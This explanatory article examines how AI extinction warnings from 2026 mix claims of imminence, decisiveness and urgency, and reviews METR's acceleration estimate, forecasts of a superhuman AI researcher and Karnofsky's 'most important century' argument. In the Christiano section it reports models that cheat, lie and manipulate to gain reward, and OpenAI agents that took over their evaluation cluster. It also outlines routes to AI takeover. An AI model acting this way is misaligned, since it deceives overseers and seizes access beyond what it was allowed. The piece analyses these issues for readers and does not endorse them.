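# Imminence and urgency claims in AI extinction warnings

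## What is claimed when AI extinction is called near

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Many people who give such warnings add that the danger is close, that what happens now will determine what comes later, and that someone must act immediately. In September 2026, three such statements reached a very large audience in little more than a week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whose research helped found modern AI, said that lawmakers had perhaps a year left to set safeguards.

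The speakers had different events in mind and gave different timelines for them, but newspapers reported these statements as a single alarm. Four terms help distinguish the statements.

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, and most extinction warnings are about it rather than today's systems.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one that does the next round of work faster.

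Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers intended. People can notice and correct it in a weak system, but they might not be able to in a superintelligent one.

AI takeover means AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists two broad paths to catastrophe: loss of control, and people turning very powerful AI into a weapon.

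### The wording of the September 2026 warnings

Coxon posted his statement on X late on Tuesday 8 September, according to Fortune (2026). The copy that Harici (2026) embedded is dated 9 September, probably because of a time-zone difference. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. In the text that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Here he reports what other people believe, with a time limit but no probability beyond the word "could". Some people end the decade with 2029 and others with 2030, so the limit falls either a little more than three years after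 his post or a little more than four.

Hubinger replied within hours. He confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A decade from that evening ends in September 2036. According to NDTV, he also said in his reply that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors), joined in, giving a shorter period and including outcomes other than extinction. According to Axios, he wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly "in the next few years".

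Hinton spoke on 16 September at the US Capitol, where Senator Bernie Sanders had invited members of Congress to a closed briefing. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which took the quotation from NBC News. NDTV Profit places the answer inside the briefing, but the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), which also relied on NBC, reports that he gave it afterwards. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* for the Greek edition of HuffPost, also reports that he gave the warning as he left.

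The year more clearly means the time in which Congress can still set safeguards. The arrival of superintelligence is a separate event, and Hinton cited researchers who now expect it in "only a few years". He was less definite about how likely a disaster is. Days before the briefing, he called the risk of losing control significant and said that experts were guessing at the odds, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.

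Press reports changed both the dates and the events in the warnings. Axios opened its report on Coxon, Hubinger and Marks by writing that all three had warned of AI destroying humans "this decade", which cuts Hubinger's ten years to about four at most. Axios later wrote in the same report that nobody was warning of AI as an imminent high-level threat, which is consistent with the opening only if "imminent" means something like this month. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, wrote "within the decade", which fits Coxon's limit and Hubinger's equally well. Coxon warned of AI killing everyone, which PBS softened to a threat to human life. Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* changed Hinton's warning twice. It replaced superintelligence with general intelligence (roughly, AI at the human level), and a year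 for safeguards with a year "to control AI". None of these changes is large, but a reader who saw only the press versions could conclude that a Nobel laureate expects machines to escape human control by September 2027, which Hinton did not say.

### Imminence, decisiveness and urgency

People who call AI extinction "near" may be making three different claims. The imminence claim is that the feared event will happen soon. The decisiveness claim is that the present period shapes the long-run future more than other periods do. The urgency claim is that people must act now because waiting would mean losing the chance. Speakers often make all three together, but any one can be true while the other two are false.

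Suppose astronomers discover that a huge comet will strike the Earth in eight months. Only a mission launched in the previous century could have deflected it, and nobody launched one. The imminence claim is true, but the decisiveness claim is false because the outcome was already fixed in the previous century. The urgency claim is also false, because nobody can now prevent the impact, however soon they act.

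Now suppose that a world assembly opens today and will spend sixty years writing a constitution that no later generation can amend. People fear that it will end in permanent tyranny, but that outcome is sixty years away. The delegates may rewrite any clause until the final session, so they would lose nothing by idling for the first year. But the assembly's decades shape the long-run future more than any others, so only the decisiveness claim holds.

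A problem can be urgent without being imminent or marking a turning point in history. Suppose poison buried in a disused mine will reach one valley's wells in two hundred years, and engineers can seal the shaft only this summer, before it floods permanently. They must act now, even though the harm is two centuries away and limited to one valley.

Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade is an imminence claim. His statement that no other human activity is as dangerous compares AI with other activities, though readers may mistake it for a decisiveness claim, which compares the present with other times. Hinton's "maybe a year" is an urgency claim, which he supports with an imminence claim about superintelligence. The first period is one year and the second is a few years, because safeguards have to be in place before superintelligence arrives. After hearing him, Senator Elizabeth Warren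 made a more urgent claim. In SBS's account, she said that people had the last few minutes left in which to keep meaningful control of AI agents. Her claim also implies decisiveness if control, once lost, stays lost.

Figures showing that AI systems are improving faster than expected are relevant to the imminence claim. They do not settle whether a law passed this year would achieve more than a better law passed in two years, and they are even less relevant to how the present compares with the year 1500 or the year 3000.

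### Time until what

An imminence claim is incomplete until the speaker names the event. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed six endpoints that people have in mind when they discuss how long is left. His list, under the heading "Time Until What?", followed forecasts with very near dates from the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano. The table applies each endpoint to one invented sentence, "We have three years left."

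| Endpoint in Mowshowitz's list | What "We have three years left" then means |
|---|---|
| An AI system with a particular capability | In three years some company will own an AI that can, for example, do the work of its research staff. Nobody need have come to harm. |
| An impact in the physical world | In three years AI will have changed something outside the computer, perhaps a factory, perhaps a war. |
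| The point of no return | In three years human decisions will, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. Daily life may look the same as before. |
| AI in charge of AI research | In three years AI systems will develop their own successors, with people functionally out of the loop. |
| Visible takeover | In three years AI systems will clearly be in charge. People may still be alive. |
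| Everyone dead | In three years there will be no humans. |

The rows are not a strict sequence. The point of no return could pass long before anyone notices a takeover, so a person who expects extinction in ten years can consistently believe that only two years remain to prevent it. Mowshowitz argues that the early endpoints lead to the later ones, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher (the AI Futures Project's term for AI that the company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI) can use it to build better systems, and superintelligence follows quickly. That argument has its own premises, so someone can accept a forecast for the first row without accepting one for the last. Mowshowitz himself gives lower odds for the later endpoints. He sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but considers it realistic but unlikely that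 humanity passes the point of no return or loses control of the future that year.

Specialists also misread one another on this point. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he strongly feared that in three to twelve months people "might no longer be in control of our future". In the replies, which Mowshowitz collected, a commenter who writes as janus asked what people meant by the phrase, and whether it was something concrete, such as AI systems preventing humans from shutting them down. An OpenAI employee known as roon answered with two readings that span nearly the whole table: some people were using the phrase as a euphemism for total human extinction, and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to machines bit by bit.

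Coxon gave separate timeframes for two events in a single thread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that AI models will "soon be superhuman systems" able to hack anything and acquire real power. He used "by the end of the decade" for everyone being dead. A reader who applies "soon" to the deaths gets a more alarming message than Coxon wrote.

Readers can similarly mistake the probability of one outcome for that of another. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for AI "catastrophe", a word that also covers disasters most people survive. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misalignment would stop a person from going about life normally. Shlegeris counted death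 and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons. Wennerberg likens this to Hubinger's statement, but Hubinger's figure covers the death of all humans over ten years, while Shlegeris's covers any of several disasters over one year, so one can't infer from them that the danger doubled between September and November.

### Four ways of stating nearness

Once the event is clear, speakers still have several ways of saying that it is close.

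The plainest claim is that extinction will come on a specific day or in a specific year. Neither Coxon, Hubinger nor Hinton named a year in which humanity will die. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came closer when he wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening in 2027 "after all". But he was dating an intelligence explosion, not extinction, and the forecasts he was summarizing are probabilities that assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

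Others give a window, such as "within this generation" or "within this decade". These phrases set only a latest date, and the event could happen at any time before it. Similar phrases can set dates years apart. In September 2026, "by the end of the decade" can mean by December 2029, while "within the next decade" means by September 2036. "Generation" is even less precise, since it can mean about twenty-five years or the lifetime of the youngest person now alive.

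A writer can also call an event near without giving a time window, by saying that it may come at any moment. Aleteia, a Catholic website, answered Coxon in roughly this way. Its writer granted that AI might turn against people, held that nobody knows when or how the world will end, and told readers to turn to God today rather than tomorrow because the date is unknown. In the exchange about Lifland, janus similarly suggested that people had perhaps already lost control three months earlier. If there is no sign when the point of no return passes, it could come next year or tonight, or it could have passed last summer.

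Forecasters prefer to spread a probability over the years. Let F(t) be the chance that the event has happened by time t. A complete forecast gives F for every year, and the median is the year in which F reaches one half. Hubinger gave only one point, F(2036) > 0.10, with human extinction as the event, and many different curves pass through it. If the risk were the same every year, a total of 10% over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, and F would be about 3.4% at the end of 2029 and 4.4% at the end of 2030. On that assumption, a newspaper that moves his 10% to "this decade" more than doubles the near-term risk he described. The assumption is surely wrong in detail, because Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk and fears a system that does not exist yet. His curve would stay low until superintelligence arrives and then climb, so his figure for 2030 depends on when he expects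 superintelligence, and his statement doesn't give that date.

His statement also doesn't give a median. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI ever kills everyone has no median date for extinction, because F never reaches one half. The same person may well have a median of 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland now does. So when a news report attaches a median year to an extinction warning, the year is usually a forecast of when AI will reach some capability, and the reader still needs to know how likely the forecaster thinks extinction is.

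## How forecasters arrive at short timelines

Lifland's median of 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026. Lifland and his colleagues name a report on the pace of research inside Anthropic as the biggest single influence on their new dates. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had published that report five days earlier.

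### What METR measured, what it judged and what Anthropic redacted

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. They reviewed internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

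METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Forecasts of short timelines rest only partly on measurement. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on AECI 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied how it analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers.

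A ratio like this can be high because the recent rate is high or because the old rate was low. If Anthropic now gains 19 points a year and used to gain 10, the ratio is 1.9. If a fairer figure for the earlier years is 13.5, the same current rate gives a ratio of 1.4. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate may be too high. The technology writer Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

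The recent trend also depends on a few models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because METR added models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without them, someone could reasonably have seen a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

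METR guesses that AI itself now causes about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training models. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's view on compute, because spending also buys researchers, data and experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with the 80% estimate. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. AI progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

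Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. METR had also tried to measure the speed-up in an experiment where software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded in February that the results were unreliable and probably too low.

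Outsiders cannot check how METR weighed all this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Members of its own team still disagreed with one another after seeing the evidence, and the twofold estimate is the view of most of the staff on the project. However, the redactions do not necessarily hide reasons for doubt. METR also compared the public and private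 versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL, thought the public one understated the acceleration.

### From an acceleration to a date

Lifland and his co-authors calculate from METR's figures that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives about the same number. An acceleration of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that gain, so the speed-up from AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. (The 1.7 that Anthropic gave for Haiku 5.5 is a different quantity, since it covers every cause.) Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6. The low end is within the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, which according to Mowshowitz was 1.15 to 1.3.

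The forecasters stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and employees who work faster still have to wait for the same machines.

In August the group had published forecasts from its AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI progress feeds back into AI research. Even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. After METR's report, the group estimated in six ways when SAR would arrive.

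| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

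The filtered model is the old simulation with most of its runs discarded. Each run simulates one possible future, using different values for uncertain quantities. The filter keeps the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and the forecast is the median date for SAR among them. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 had reached that speed-up. Filtering is a good way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound. But if the surprise arose because the model is wrong, the remaining runs may match November's figure by accident and be a poor guide to 2027. The authors looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusions. They also tried a stricter filter that additionally requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This gives later dates, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the remaining runs.

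Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Many forecasters think it is the main reason AI companies still need human researchers. The straight-line method extends the recent rate of AI progress until AI has enough taste to count as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and assumes that automation brings no further acceleration. The result is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so it is not an independent check on that model.

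Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's output. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate it for coding. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and continue the trend until the uplift is large enough for full automation. For example, if the uplift is 3 and the remainder doubles every six months, the remainder grows from 2 to 8 in a year and the uplift reaches 9. They came to prefer this method to their older one, which used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knows what task length would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite length would.

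If employees exaggerate their gains by a constant factor, the forecast date moves less than one might expect. In the example, reporting four times the true gain makes the forecast two doublings, or one year, too early. Exaggeration that grows over time causes a larger error because it makes the doubling time look too short. The gain reported in Anthropic's polls rose from about sixfold to twelvefold within months, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that rise was real. The authors acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic, but they also suspect that an exponential trend is too cautious. In any case, the method that depends most directly on self-reports gives the latest of the six dates.

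Doubting the self-reports can even bring the forecast date forward. The authors reason that each additional point on the capabilities index must speed up research more now than it did a year ago, and they extrapolate that increase linearly. If the employees' reports are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, SAR arrives in July, because today's speed-up must have built up in less time and so must be growing faster.

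The method based on automation levels uses Anthropic's graph of its research tasks, sorted by how much of the work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, extended the same data and got a similar result, which Mowshowitz quotes. Todd projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the ones AI has already taken over, but automation will slow if AI took over the easiest tasks first.

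Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, built a toy model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. In such a singularity, better AI software speeds up research on AI software by enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if nobody adds more chips. Suppose one doubling of capability takes six months and each later doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, and so on, and together they never take more than eighteen months. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, progress slows. The shortening of the doublings is an assumption of the model, so the model cannot be evidence for it. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times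 during the project.

Five of the six methods give dates in 2027, but the forecasts are far from independent. Most of them use data from one company over roughly the same period, so an error in those data would shift several dates together.

The authors also base their judgement on evidence outside these methods. All of them think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

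### Christiano's argument from mathematics

Paul Christiano gave an equally near date in three public lectures in November 2026, but for AI takeover. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and until recently he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

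His forecast starts from mathematics, where AI has already begun to automate research. He expects it to automate AI research too, which would bring much faster gains in capability within a year or two. Soon afterwards, there could be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best humans at almost everything. Recent events in mathematics make the comparison harder to dismiss. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

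Those lines are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model that works on mathematics can therefore make a huge number of attempts and have them checked with little effort. Some machine-learning research is similar, since a new training method either improves the test score or doesn't. But testing an idea at full scale can take weeks and a great deal of hardware, and someone has to decide which ideas to test. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson finds it plausible that AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and coding because results there are easy to verify, and he doubts that the gains will carry over to most other work. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The analogy is therefore a good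 reason to expect rapid automation of the parts of AI research that a computer can score, but a weaker reason to expect it for the rest.

Faster research would lead to a takeover only if AI systems also tried to seize control. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He points to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks it developed almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

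In the first lecture he said there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk "even in the next six to 12 months", though much of the risk comes later. He also said that no quantitative model or record of similar cases can supply a probability, so any number is a subjective opinion. His own is "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to take the fastest path. He gave no figure for realistic policies but called the risk under them "exceptionally high". It would be wrong to quote him as predicting a 50% chance of takeover within a year, because that combines his probability for one scenario with the shortest period he mentioned.

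### Forecasters who expect more time

Mowshowitz takes the same evidence seriously and still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same acceleration. He warns that a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.

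In a February 2026 forecast, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with only eight parameters, and got 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa did not have the autumn's data, and 99% automation isn't the same milestone as SAR. Even so, two models from the same family, run nine months apart, gave dates that differed by about five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median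 year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. Someone who holds both of the experts' median views gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

This definition is far more demanding than SAR, which requires superiority in only one occupation. It is not clearly more demanding than TED-AI, which must beat top experts and not just the 90th percentile, but only at "virtually all" tasks rather than in every occupation. Differences in definition can therefore explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but they can't reconcile a median of 2050 with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report, and has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

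In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, predicted that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters, so the four-year gap probably comes from how the questions define general AI.

Naam disputes the idea that benchmark trends show how soon AI will be able to do research by itself. He uses data released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs real tasks inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. That gap alone would not rule out short timelines. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so if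 the length of real tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would reach the present benchmark estimate for OpenAI in less than two years. Naam's more important finding is that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and the gap will widen if that continues.

Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that handles many quarter-hour tasks could save a company a lot of time. But SAR has to work without people, so slow growth on real tasks is a stronger objection to a 2027 date for SAR than to METR's estimate of the present speed-up. Naam's series may also understate models' improvement, if researchers give them harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust them. And he has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

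Hanson does not take the acceleration at face value and lists other explanations for the doubling, including a one-time jump, benchmarks that no longer measure well, and companies training their models to do well on the metrics. If it was a one-time jump, METR could have measured the past year correctly, and every extrapolation from it would still give dates that are too early. A few more models from 2027 should help distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace.

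This kind of evidence may not bring the two sides together. Economists and people in the AI industry have disagreed for years about how much AI will change the economy, even when they had incentives to agree. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they differ more in their starting assumptions than in their beliefs about AI.

### From a capability to human deaths

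Lifland and his co-authors use six methods that estimate only when a SAR will arrive. For extinction to follow, a company must use the SAR to build superintelligence, the superintelligence must be misaligned and gain control, and people must then die. The forecasters argue for part of this sequence. They think companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that a misaligned one that improves itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

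A shorter timeline doesn't by itself raise the probability of extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that SAR leads to everyone's death, and then moves its expected arrival from 2030 to 2027. The danger comes three years sooner, but its probability is still 15%. That probability rises only if the forecaster also believes the three lost years would have made people safer.

Some people who accept rapid progress in AI capabilities expect the economy to change much more slowly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years, and think 4–5% is more reasonable to expect. Slower growth wouldn't rule out an AI takeover, which would not have to wait for factories and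 offices to reorganize. Christiano devoted his second lecture to how AI systems could overpower people through hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons.

He also distinguishes takeover from death. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he would count a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived. His strongest statement about death was that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely way they would die. Heart disease causes about one death in five in the United States, so for an average American this would imply a lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident of at least roughly 20%. He gave no date, and the statement is about each listener's own death, which could happen in a disaster that most of humanity survives.

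## The argument that this century decides the future

Even if AI soon automates research, this century could still matter no more than the next. Holden Karnofsky (2021) made the best-known case that it matters more in *The "most important century" blog post series*. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, he spent the first part of his career on straightforward ways of helping people in poor countries and was very reluctant to accept the idea.

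### Karnofsky's four premises

Karnofsky's argument begins with PASTA, his name for AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gave PASTA a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He compared these figures with an estimate by Tom Davidson that deliberately ignores how AI works and considers only how long and how hard people have tried to build it. People began in about 1956, so the coming decades will hold a large share of all the effort ever made, and success in that time is more likely than it would be if people had already tried and failed for thousands of years. Davidson's best guess on that basis was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Many forecasters now give much nearer dates than Karnofsky did, so this premise looks stronger than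 it did in 2021.

The next premise is explosive growth, which Karnofsky defines as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. If AI can do research, a richer economy can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make it richer still. The economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and has grown by more than 2% a year since about 1800. One extrapolation of this acceleration gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky doesn't use that as his main forecast, because growth has been fairly stable for two centuries and is stagnating in the most developed economies. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next ten to fifteen years, but their doubts don't cover later decades. The rest of the argument could hold without this premise, since AI systems could take control of a slowly growing economy.

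Karnofsky then argues that civilisation will probably spread through the galaxy, if it lasts. Economic growth of 2% a year can't continue for another 10,000 years, because every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as the Earth's today. Growth may soon slow and stop, which would mean that people now live in a very brief burst of change, or it may continue for thousands of years and carry civilisation to other stars, which would make them among the first of an enormous number of people. He concludes that every view of the future is "wild". This is a good argument that the present era is unusual, but it doesn't single out this century, because by his own estimate growth could continue at today's rate for about eighty more centuries.

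The last premise is that values become fixed. Karnofsky thinks AI systems or "digital people" (minds that run on computers and can copy themselves) might build a civilisation so stable that its founders' values last for billions of years. The claim that this century decides the future depends mostly on this premise, because otherwise later generations could undo what this one did. Extinction is the exception, since it is permanent whether or not values become fixed.

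In the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky distinguishes two senses of "most important." In the weaker sense, this century is the most important for humanity, because humans stop being the main force in world events and have their best chance to influence what replaces them. He gives this at least a 50% chance if PASTA arrives this century. In the stronger sense, it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values become fixed across the galaxy. He gives this at least a 25% chance on the same condition. Multiplied by his two-thirds chance of PASTA, these figures become about 33% and 17%, close to the 15–30% he quotes for the whole claim.

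In the weaker sense, a later century could matter more to whatever comes after humans, just as some past century may have mattered most to chimpanzees. Karnofsky also says he chose the phrase mainly as a wake-up call. He would still think the series was right about what matters if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

### From Parfit to Ord

The idea is older than the current interest in AI. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces it to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." In a 2015 talk he suggested that, if there is no other intelligent life, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe.

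Parfit gave almost no argument for this. The one reason he offered in the talk was that a single disaster, such as a large asteroid, could end humanity while everyone lives on one planet. He also spoke of centuries, in the plural. If the decisive century is equally likely to be any of five, counting this one, then this century has a 20% chance of being decisive. People who say that the next few years decide everything have narrowed his claim much further.

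The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom not to. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this view in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that nuclear weapons set the present era apart from every earlier one, because the risk of humans ending their own history exceeded the natural risks for the first time. He estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), and attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence.

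MacAskill distinguishes this view from one he calls Value Lock-In, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence. In their view, whoever controls the first superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, determines how the whole future goes. Karnofsky's argument relies more on lock-in and Ord's more on danger, but an AI that killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy would fit both arguments.

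### MacAskill's objection from prior probability

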